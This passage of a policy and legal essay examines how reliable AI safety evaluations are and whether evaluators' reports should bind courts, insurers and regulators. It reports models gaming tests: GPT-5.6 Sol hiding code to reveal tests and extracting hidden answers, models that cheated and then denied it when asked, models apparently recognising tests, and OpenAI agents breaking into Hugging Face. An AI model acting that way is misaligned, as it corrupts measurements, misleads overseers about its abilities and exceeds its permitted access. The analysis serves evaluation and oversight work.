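An evaluator can't easily correct for any of this by checking whether the model mentions the test. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test (a test of whether it follows its developers' intentions) in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised the test less often, or just mentioned it less. Li and colleagues treat the rate of such remarks as a lower bound on how often tests are recognised, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

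Careful evaluators now state this doubt in their conclusions. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and marked its agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain". The possibility that a model recognises a test is most serious for reports on deception, sabotage or refusal of dangerous requests. It probably had nothing to do with Allen's accident, since an agent that can't tell two patients apart will confuse them whether or not it recognises a test.

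### Three answers from one set of tests

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, shows how much a result can depend on the evaluator's choices. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that would take a person ten hours, however long the model itself takes.

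GPT-5.6 Sol often completed METR's software tasks by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up.

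METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it lost all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). When it counted those attempts as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

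Each rule for scoring cheating is defensible. Counting cheating as failure avoids crediting the model with work it didn't do, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing but leaves too little evidence. Counting them as successes makes sense to an official worried about hacking, because breaking into the test demonstrates that skill. If a law barred the release of models with a time horizon above 40 hours, the same runs would produce a pass under METR's usual rule and a fail under either alternative, and an honest evaluator could choose any of the three rules.

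The ranking of models also changes. At 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A judge who read only that figure would not know that it depended on a scoring rule.

Despite the failed measurement, METR judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks, and so did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own figures, which a reader might assume an outside evaluation had replaced. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks later, the model does not reach even the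 lower High threshold for self-improvement. METR's post addresses only the Critical threshold.

OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It found the model's cheating mildly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught such behaviour and OpenAI had reported it. METR may worry more if later models misbehave much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

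### How far do evaluators agree?

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

Agreement on how much the models cheat is harder to establish. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the testing company Gray Swan found rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, across 25 scenarios, to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan used different tests from METR and UK AISI, and the one model METR measured was neither of these two, so the figures neither confirm nor contradict METR's.

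The Frontier Model Forum says this is a general difficulty. Evaluators design and analyse their tests differently, and without common technical standards their results are hard to compare. Repeating another evaluator's test requires a nearly identical version of the model and full details of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and evaluators often can't get these. The same model may also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and a slight change of wording may shift the result.

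Li and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence, because they varied the method while keeping the subject fixed. Earlier researchers had taken the real conversations used for comparison from whatever models were available. Li and colleagues found that the choice of source model explained about 11% of the variation in scores and could change which models ranked highest. Questions that worked well on one model did little better than chance on others. They also mention a 2025 comparison by Ivanov, in which questioning models about the same transcripts in different ways gave conflicting results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, similarly concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless the evaluator states which kind of awareness it measured.

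Two firms could therefore examine Allen's agent and reach opposite conclusions without either being negligent, if one tested misspelt names and the other identical names. If the first report were conclusive, the result of her lawsuit would depend on which firm the developer happened to hire.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state how much confidence each audit can support. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) run from a short check of one system to continuous verification of a whole company. Each higher level gives the auditor more time and access, which removes some of the ways the auditor could be wrong. The costs are rough estimates, and the dates are as given in January 2026.

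| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, company records and staff interviews | Faults in areas the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
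| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, if investment began soon |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods unknown to the designers of the checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, if investment began soon |

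The gap between the second and third levels matters most to a court, because only the top two levels aim to catch most deliberate deception. At AAL-1 the auditor largely trusts the company's statements. At AAL-2 it checks a sample of them and confirms that the model it examined is the one in use, but it assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. Brundage and colleagues concluded that neither of the top two levels was yet technically or organisationally feasible. They count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits to reach AAL-1. Apollo's four months inside OpenAI, with access to training data, look closer to AAL-2.

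The levels were designed for companies that build the most advanced models. The test of Allen's agent, with its 1,000 simulated renewals, would reach AAL-1 at best, and a small developer would probably be reluctant to pay $300,000 for more assurance. If the developer had hidden an earlier failure on identical names, the evaluator would have had little chance of finding it. Brundage and colleagues do not claim certainty even for AAL-4.

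### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

All these sources of error feed into one calculation, known as Bayes' rule. It starts with the odds that a system is unsafe before anyone tests it, and adjusts them for the result:

odds of unsafe after a pass = prior odds × P(pass if unsafe) / P(pass if safe)

An unsafe system here is one that does not meet the standard. The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose 10% of the systems sent for testing are unsafe, so the prior odds that a system is unsafe are 1 to 9. Suppose also that safe systems pass 95% of the time. If a strict evaluator passes only 20% of unsafe systems, the odds that a passed system is unsafe are 1/9 × 0.20/0.95, or about 0.023, which is a probability of about 2.3%.

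In the same calculation with 1,000 systems, 900 are safe and 855 of them pass. The other 100 are unsafe, and the number that pass depends on the evaluator.

| Evaluator (illustrative) | Unsafe systems that pass, out of 100 | All systems that pass, out of 1,000 | Chance that a passed system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |
| Middling | 60 | 915 | 6.6% |
| Lenient | 90 | 945 | 9.5% |

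A pass from the strict evaluator cuts the risk from 10% to less than 2.5%. A pass from the lenient evaluator cuts it only to 9.5%, so a court learns almost nothing from it. The two reports may have the same confident wording and the same certificate. An evaluator's overall pass rate doesn't reveal much about its strictness either, because the lenient firm passes about 95% of its clients and the strict one about 88%.

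A failed test is also more informative when the evaluator is strict. The strict evaluator fails 80 unsafe systems and 45 safe ones, so 64% of the systems it fails are unsafe. For the lenient evaluator, the figure is 18%.

An evaluator can be lenient in this sense without acting in bad faith. If it never tests cases where patients have identical names, it will pass every agent whose only fault is confusing those patients. Payment by the client can raise the pass rate for unsafe systems further, as the Gujarat audits suggest, but a gap in the tests alone can make a pass nearly worthless as evidence.

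A pass also proves less when more of the systems sent for testing are unsafe. If half were unsafe, a system that passed the strict evaluator would still have a 17% chance of being unsafe. The unsafe share may well be that high among early versions of a new kind of product, which are the products developers most want certified.

A second evaluation helps only if it uses different tests. If two middling evaluators make independent errors, a system that passes both has a 4.2% chance of being unsafe, compared with 6.6% after one pass. If both test the system on the same 1,000 misspelt names, the second pass adds almost no evidence of safety. Regulators therefore have a reason to want evaluators to use different methods, even though this makes their results harder to compare.

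The calculation depends most on the share of unsafe systems that pass, and a court will rarely know it. Someone could estimate it by giving evaluators systems with planted faults and counting how many they catch, or by re-testing a sample of systems that passed. Without that estimate, a judge can only examine the method and ask what kinds of fault it would have missed.

Evidence from real use can answer the question more directly. Allen's logs contain 11 failures, so the agent could have met the standard that month only if it had handled at least 2,200 uncertain cases and got nearly all the others right. Jurors who see both the report and the logs can make that calculation. If the law made the report conclusive, they would have to treat the chance that the agent was unsafe as zero, whether the evaluator's record justified 2.3% or 9.5%.

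## Whom can a jointly chosen evaluation bind?

If the developer, the insurer and the hospital agree to treat the evaluator's report as final, English courts will hold them to it even if the evaluator got the answer wrong. The US Constitution sets only loose limits on a statute that takes away Ruth Allen's claim, but stricter limits on one that forces a federal agency to accept the report.

### The parties who agreed

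In an expert determination, the parties to a contract ask an outside expert to answer a particular question and agree to accept the answer. Haynes Boone's *You do the maths* (2026) lists typical questions, such as whether goods meet a specification, what a company's shares are worth and how much to adjust the price in an energy contract. Whether the prescription agent met its standard is the same kind of question.

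The English Court of Appeal set out the basic rule in *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services plc* (1992). The price of some shares depended on the amount of certain sales, and the contract made an accounting firm's figure for those sales conclusive. The accountants gave a figure without reasons. One side complained that they had left out some transactions, according to isurv's *Jones and another v Sherwood Computer Services plc*, a case note for surveyors. The court held the parties to the figure because the accountants had not materially departed from their instructions. Lord Justice Dillon said a judge should first ask what the parties had agreed to send to the expert, and then what kind of mistake the expert had made.

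The kind of mistake matters. As IBB Law's *Court of Appeal sets aside expert’s share valuation* summarises, the parties are bound by the result if the expert makes an error while carrying out the instructions, but not if the expert departs from them, because the parties never agreed to accept a result reached that way.

The courts apply this strictly. In *Veba Oil Supply and Trading GmbH v Petrotrade Inc* (2001), a dispute over gas oil, the contract specified a test called D1298, but the inspector used another, D4052. *Building*, a British construction magazine, explains that D4052 was ten times more accurate, and both sides agreed that a cargo which passed it would also pass D1298. The buyer could still challenge the inspector's certificate, because it was entitled to the test it had specified.

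So the hospital's position depends on how the three parties wrote the evaluator's instructions. If they left the choice of test cases to the evaluator, its failure to include identical names was a mistake, and the hospital has to accept the report. If they listed identical names among the cases, the evaluator departed from its instructions by leaving them out, and the report binds nobody. If the contract had fixed all 1,000 cases in advance and the evaluator had replaced 50 of them with identical names on its own initiative, the developer could have refused to accept the result, even though the test would have been better.

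### A jointly chosen inspector who was wrong

The closest decided case to the hospital's concerns a cargo of fuel oil. In 2018 Septo, a trading company, bought about 41,000 tonnes from Tintrade, to be loaded at Ventspils in Latvia. The companies chose an inspector acceptable to both, split the cost equally and agreed that its findings on quality would bind them except in cases of fraud or manifest error. The inspector, SGS, took samples from the onshore storage tanks and measured 0.04% on a test for sediment, well under the contract's limit of 0.1%. A sample taken after the voyage measured 0.37%.

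The trial judge found that the fuels in the seven tanks were incompatible, so the oil exceeded the limit once it was blended on the ship, and that the shore samples did not represent what the buyer received. He awarded Septo $3,058,801, but the Court of Appeal overturned the whole award. In *Septo Trading Inc. v Tintrade Ltd*, Lord Justice Males (2021) treated "final", "binding" and "conclusive" as meaning the same thing in such a clause. He wrote that the parties could reasonably have made the certificate mere evidence, but had not. Since two sets of samples from a liquid cargo rarely match exactly, a binding certificate gives both sides some certainty.

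Septo had also argued at trial that SGS failed to follow its instructions, which called for a "representative composite sample" from the shore tanks. The judge rejected this argument, and Septo dropped it on appeal. A general instruction to test "representative" cases might not help the hospital much either, because the agent's fault appeared only outside the simulation, when the agent handled the neighbouring clinics' records, much as the sediment appeared when the fuels mixed in the ship.

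### What counts as a manifest error

If parties agree to accept an expert's finding and make no exceptions, it binds them even when it is obviously wrong, unless there was fraud or the expert materially departed from the instructions. Many contracts therefore add an exception for manifest error. One standard definition is an error that is "obvious or easily demonstrable without extensive investigation".

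The latest ruling on "manifest error" concerned West Ham United's lease of the London Olympic Stadium. The club's owners had to share some of the profit if they sold their interests, and an expert calculated the amount due. The High Court set the calculation aside for manifest errors, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 23 February 2026. According to Fenwick Elliott's *WH Holding Ltd v London Stadium LLP (Formerly E20 Stadium LLP)*, a judge must first decide whether the expert made an error, and then whether the error was so obvious that nobody could reasonably disagree. The expert's reading of the contract was arguable, so it stood, though Hanke (2026), in *Manifesting grounds for challenge*, thinks it was most likely wrong.

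Hanke contrasts this with *Nawaz-Khan v UAP Ltd*, also from 2026, in which an expert made a manifest error by ignoring the obvious meaning of a clause and following a calculation that the judge called irrational.

The evaluator in the hospital case may also have had to interpret a contract. Perhaps it tested only misspelt names and missing birth dates because it thought an agent "cannot be sure" of a record only when some detail is missing or wrong. The hospital would reply that two patients with the same name and birth date are the clearest example of uncertainty. A judge might agree with the hospital and still uphold the report if the evaluator's reading was arguable. An arithmetic error would be easier to challenge. If the evaluator's records showed 989 correct stops and the report gave 998, the error would be manifest.

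A manifest error clause does not guarantee a quick end to the dispute. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument that judges should decide these challenges in a shortened process based essentially on documents, and allowed for an ordinary trial. Hanke advises parties to state exactly which errors they want to be able to challenge. For example, the hospital could ask for a right to challenge any mistake in the choice of test cases and leave the scoring final.

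### How this differs from arbitration

An arbitrator hears evidence and argument from both sides and makes an award, which courts enforce much as they would a judgment. An expert can investigate alone. CMS's *Expert Determination* describes the process as fairly cheap, quick and confidential, but notes that the law on an expert's role is less developed and that the result is hard to challenge. If the losing side won't comply with the expert's decision, the winner normally has to sue for breach of contract.

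Expert clauses also tend to cover less than arbitration clauses. New Law Journal's *Balance of Power* (2013) reports Lord Justice Thomas's view that arbitration usually replaces the courts for the whole dispute, while an expert clause generally assumes that some other procedure will deal with the rest. A developer that wanted to keep every dispute with the hospital out of court would need an arbitration clause as well.

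American law varies by state. Delaware's courts draw much the same line as English courts. But California's arbitration statute also covers agreements for valuations, appraisals and similar proceedings, so a court there might treat a clause that made an evaluator's finding final as an arbitration agreement, which would bring procedural protections.

### What the developer, insurer and hospital can settle

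The contract can make the report final for delivery and payment without taking away the hospital's right to complain later. In a 2023 case, a shop lease made the landlord's yearly certificate of service charges "conclusive" unless it contained manifest or mathematical error or fraud (UK Supreme Court press summary, 2023). The tenant had to pay the certified sum but could still try to recover charges it did not owe, a result Rowan (2023) describes in *An Inconclusive Account* as "pay now, argue later".

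The standard terms in the fuel oil case were meant to achieve the same compromise by making the certificate binding only "for invoicing purposes". Males found that this limit had no effect there, because the buyer's bank had to pay against the shipping documents anyway. The limit would matter to a hospital that pays a software company directly, since the hospital could not withhold the fee while it disputed the test but could sue for a refund.

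American property insurance offers a partial model for the insurer's promise to accept the evaluation report. Appraisers set the amount of a loss, while courts usually decide whether the policy covers it. The AI contract would need to name the software version and an expiry date, or the insurer might be held to a finding about a system the developer no longer sells.

The law also limits these bargains. Hanke points out that a party may be able to challenge such a clause under Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. This is most likely to matter when the developer imposes its standard terms on a small clinic.

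The hospital may have more to lose by agreeing than it realises. Suppose Allen sues the hospital for letting an agent send prescriptions that no person had approved, and wins $2 million. The hospital would want the developer to reimburse it because the agent did not meet the standard, but it has promised not to dispute that the agent did. Commodity traders can avoid this problem. Professor Bridge, an authority on international sales quoted by Males, observes that a buyer who accepts a binding certificate can put the same term in its own contracts when it resells the goods. The hospital has no contract with Allen, so it cannot do this. It could ask its own patients to sign a form making the report final, but a court might not enforce it. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release from negligence claims that a hospital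 had required for admission.

### Outsiders

Even a court's judgment doesn't normally bind people who took no part in the case. The US Supreme Court explained why in *Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), which Open Casebook's *Non-Party Preclusion* reproduces. Greg Herrick, who owned a vintage aeroplane, sued the Federal Aviation Administration for technical documents about it and lost. His friend Brent Taylor then sued for the same documents, using the same lawyer. The lower courts dismissed Taylor's case because Herrick had been his "virtual representative". The Supreme Court reversed because Taylor was entitled to his own day in court. He had not controlled, financed or joined the first lawsuit, and there was no evidence that he had known of it.

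The Court recognised six groups of exceptions, and the first five give the developer little help against Allen. She did not agree to accept the result, and she has no relevant legal relationship with a party, such as having bought property from one. Nobody represented her as a trustee or in a class action, she did not control the proceedings, and she is not suing as a stand-in for the hospital. The developer would have a weaker claim than the one the Court rejected if it argued that the hospital looked after patients' interests when it helped choose the evaluator. Herrick wanted exactly what Taylor wanted and argued for it before a judge, whereas the evaluator held no hearing and the hospital had other patients in mind.

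The sixth exception covers special statutory schemes, such as bankruptcy, that bar later claims by people who took no part in the original proceeding, if the scheme satisfies due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment by the law. A legislature that wanted the report to defeat Allen's claim would have to use a scheme like this or change the law governing the claim.

### Can a statute stop Allen from proving the fact?

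The Supreme Court was once suspicious of laws that forbid a person to prove a fact. In *Vlandis v. Kline* (1973), Connecticut charged out-of-state students higher university fees and classified some of them as non-residents for as long as they studied there, even if they had since moved to Connecticut for good. The Court struck the rule down because the presumption of non-residence was not always true and the state had reasonable ways to find out who lived there.

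Allen could make the same argument. An agent with a favourable report doesn't always meet the standard, and her logs are a reasonable way to check whether this one did.

But the Court soon retreated. Concetta Salfi's husband died less than six months after their wedding, and the Social Security Act denied survivors' benefits to most widows who had been married for less than nine months, to discourage sham marriages. She could not get the benefits even by proving that her marriage was genuine. The Court upheld the rule in *Weinberger v. Salfi* (1975), partly because she was claiming public money. A year later, in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.*, coal companies challenged a law that conclusively presumed miners with an advanced form of black lung disease to be totally disabled. The Court reasoned that Congress could simply have ordered compensation for every miner with the disease, whether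 disabled or not, so it made no constitutional difference that Congress had written the rule as a presumption.

*Usery* is a serious obstacle for Allen. The first version of California's SB 813 gave developers of certified systems a defence, rather than presuming that the systems were safe. A legislature that can create that defence directly can probably reach the same result by making the report conclusive.

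She can distinguish the case. Congress itself decided, for all miners, that advanced black lung disease justified compensation. A conclusive-report statute would instead leave the decision about each agent to a private firm that the defendant had helped choose, and would stop the injured person from showing that the firm was wrong. That argument is reasonable, but no Supreme Court decision clearly adopts it, and a judge might answer that the legislature was only offering developers an incentive to get tested.

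Legislatures also have wide power to narrow injury claims openly. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned nuclear plants challenged a federal statute that capped the industry's liability for an accident at $560 million. The Supreme Court upheld the cap and repeated an old principle that nobody has a vested right in a rule of the common law, the law that judges make. It also found that the statute gave victims a fair substitute for an ordinary lawsuit, so it did not have to decide whether the Constitution requires one. A statute that made Allen's claim worthless and gave her no compensation fund would raise the question the Court left open.

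State constitutions may protect her better. Many of them guarantee access to the courts or a remedy for injuries, and in the 1980s the highest courts of Florida and Texas struck down caps on damages under such clauses. A legislature can change the rules for future accidents fairly freely, but courts often treat an existing claim as a kind of property, so a statute passed after Allen's injury would be harder to defend.

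### The regulator

Binding a regulator to a private finding raises a separate problem, because it would give a private firm some of the government's power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of their industry. The Court objected especially to giving this power to private people whose interests often conflict with those of the people they would govern. In 1940, it upheld a replacement law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them.

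In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court applied the same distinction to a modern agency. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telephone carriers for a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's costs and adds up the carriers' projected revenues, and the FCC uses these figures to set the rate each carrier pays. The Court upheld this arrangement by six votes to three, reasoning that an agency may take recommendations from private parties if it keeps the power to decide. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget, can revise its figures, and reconsiders its decisions from scratch when somebody complains.

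The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamps the figures. The Court replied that it is enough if the recommendation can't take effect without the agency's approval, however rarely the agency disagrees. A low rate of disagreement might have an innocent explanation, such as private discussions before the company submits its figures.

A regulator of hospital software could therefore adopt nearly every favourable report it received without breaking this rule. The doctrine protects the regulator's power to say no but does not ensure that it has the staff or the curiosity to use that power. If an official read the evaluator's summary and approved the prescription agent within ten minutes, the approval would probably be valid under this doctrine.

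A law that made the report the approval would be much riskier, and joint selection would not make it safer. The FCC controls the company that advises it, whereas the developer, insurer and hospital choose their own evaluator. All three may gain from keeping the agent in use, while the people it could injure have no vote, and in that respect the three resemble the coal producers of 1936.

Lawmakers might compromise by making a favourable report official unless the agency objects within, say, 14 days. The FCC's rules contain a similar deadline, which the challengers attacked. The Court accepted it because the FCC reviews the figures and sets the rate before the 14 days begin. An AI agency that simply let the deadline pass would have made no decision of its own, so a developer could not safely rely on the FCC case to defend the scheme.

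Congress could also exempt certified systems from agency authority. It has no general duty to regulate AI agents, and an exemption looks less like a delegation of power than a binding finding does. But if a private firm decided case by case who qualified for the exemption, an opponent could argue that the firm was in effect exercising government power. *Consumers' Research* does not resolve that argument, because the FCC kept its authority throughout.

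These are limits on federal law. States apply their own constitutions, and some are stricter. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for eradicating the boll weevil, a cotton pest, because the law gave the foundation too much power. A state can also pass a statute that keeps evaluations from binding its regulators, as Connecticut did when it made verification inadmissible in the state's own enforcement cases.

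## Are examiners appointed by a regulator or court more reliable?

When a regulator or court appoints the examiner, the developer cannot choose a lenient one. This matters because there is fairly good evidence that experts tend to favour whoever they believe hired them. But a public appointment does not make an examiner competent, and American judges nearly always decide in line with the expert they appointed. An appointed expert's mistake could therefore be harder for Ruth Allen to correct than a mistake in the report the developer paid for.

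### Choosing, paying, setting the scope and receiving the report

Different people can choose the examiner, pay for the examination, decide what to examine, and receive the findings and control who else reads them. In Allen's case, payment was the only one of these tasks that the developer handled alone.

### Britain's skilled-person reviews

In Britain, Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority to demand a report on a bank or insurer from a "skilled person", usually an accounting, law or consulting firm. Sometimes the company under review hires the skilled person with the regulator's approval, but since 2013 the regulator has also been able to make the appointment itself. In both cases the company pays and the regulator sets the questions. If the company does the hiring, the contract must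 require the skilled person to cooperate with the regulator, so the company can't use confidentiality to hide bad news.

The regulator largely controls who else reads the findings. In 2014 the FCA used its section 166 powers to have Promontory, a consulting firm, examine how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. Promontory finished in September 2016 and found widespread mistreatment. The FCA published a summary more than a year later, and the full text appeared in February 2018 only because Parliament's Treasury Committee released it. For most of that time, a business owner preparing to sue the bank could not read the best evidence.

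A health regulator with this power could have chosen the prescription agent's examiner, asked for tests on patients with identical names and billed the developer, but Allen would still have needed a way to get the report.

### The European Commission's experts

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a similar power over general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate EU-wide risks. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and fine developers that refuse them access.

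The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can call for applications and keep a standing list, from which it may appoint examiners without another competition. It can also buy the work through public procurement or appoint members of the Act's Scientific Panel directly. That panel has 60 experts serving two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (June 2026).

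To judge independence, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Finally, it must consider the expert's previous appointments by the Commission, presumably because an expert who depends on the Commission for income might want to please it. A developer may object to an expert, but the objection ends the appointment only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the legal test.

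The experts can get far more access than Allen's evaluator got from the simulated hospital. The Commission may ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that employees have. It may also order the developer to switch off logging of the experts' activity, which keeps their test questions from being used to train the next version.

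These rules do not make the experts' findings final. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing. The Commission can reopen a case it closed without a fine if the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information, or if the risks have changed significantly. The rules are weaker for outsiders. A company that builds products on the model and complained to the Commission may give its views before the case closes, but the rules on closing a case give an injured person no such right.

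The Commission does not seem to have announced an evaluation by appointed experts yet. The rules look strong as written, but there is no finished work to judge them by.

### Court-appointed experts and the breast-implant panel

American federal judges can appoint experts under Federal Rule of Evidence 706. The judge may accept nominations from the parties or choose someone else. The expert must tell both sides the findings, and either side may question the expert before trial and cross-examine them at trial. The parties can still call their own experts. In most civil cases, they share the appointed expert's fee as the judge directs. An English judge may instead limit the two sides to one expert whom they instruct together.

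The best-known American example is the litigation over silicone breast implants. In the 1990s thousands of women sued the manufacturers, claiming that silicone had given them diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama, who was handling the combined federal cases, had a selection committee look for neutral scientists. In 1996 he appointed an epidemiologist, an immunologist, a rheumatologist and a toxicologist. The federal judiciary covered the cost, roughly $800,000. Late in 1998 the four reported that the research did not show that implants caused these diseases. Lawyers for both sides questioned them on video, so that judges elsewhere could use the testimony in their own trials.

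The panel was probably right, since the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific body, reached the same conclusion in 1999. But while the panel was working, one member had financial dealings with Bristol-Myers Squibb, whose subsidiary had made implants. When the women's lawyers learned of this, they asked Judge Pointer to exclude the member's evidence, and he refused. A court can appoint an examiner carefully and still miss a conflict of interest that develops later.

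### Testing by government institutes

A government can also test models with its own staff, as UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation do. The state pays, and the developer has no say over who does the work. But testing before release grew out of voluntary agreements, so the developer has usually decided when the institute gets the model and how much of it the institute sees.

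In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues discuss who should design tests, but their reasoning also applies to running them. They think public institutes suit work that needs tight security, independence from the companies or classified information, such as testing whether a model could help someone engineer a pathogen. The drawbacks are that this costs money and does nothing to strengthen private evaluators. They also cite a study by Stein and colleagues of nine auditing regimes in other industries, in which public bodies, or private firms they appointed, tended to do more of the work where risks were high and information was sensitive. Too much public involvement could make such a regime less efficient. The pattern shows what governments have chosen to do, but not that their examinations were more accurate.

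### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement because tests of a finished model shortly before release come too late for dangers that arise while the company is already using the model internally, and they reveal little about the company's own monitoring. Apollo benefits from such work, but it gives a good example of these dangers. During development, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

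Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work and would publish its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

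Reuters describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic, with METR in the highest. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and reviewed the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A court that reads "an independent evaluator worked inside the company" would need to know the evaluator's tier, because a favourable report from the lowest tier is published only with the developer's approval.

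On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's own programme with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the outside team and chooses which employees they may talk to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but published terms support much of the criticism. Apollo, for example, accepts that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised.

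The scope varies by assessor. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions), and thezvi quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Goodfire's work is useful engineering help, but a judge should not treat it as an outside check.

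OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Brundage and colleagues would also let companies correct factual errors, as long as they can't influence the conclusions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. The published report should then give the dates of both the finding and the repair, since someone injured between the two would need both.

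The evaluators are funded differently. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, directly, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR, by contrast, announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, partly for risk assessments and incident investigations. It can afford to lose a client, but it still needs the client's permission to do the work, and no public authority chose it or any of the other evaluators.

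The table sets these arrangements beside the public ones.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British skilled-person review | Regulator, or the firm with the regulator's approval | Firm | Regulator | Regulator, which rarely publishes them |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Commission | Commission, if it buys the work | Commission | Commission; the developer sees documents cited against it |
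| Rule 706 expert | Judge | Usually the parties | Judge | Both sides, and the jury if the expert testifies |
| Government institute | Government | Government | Institute, within the access agreed | Government and, usually, the developer |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Apparently METR's funders | METR, except for closed areas | Public, with redactions METR may dispute |
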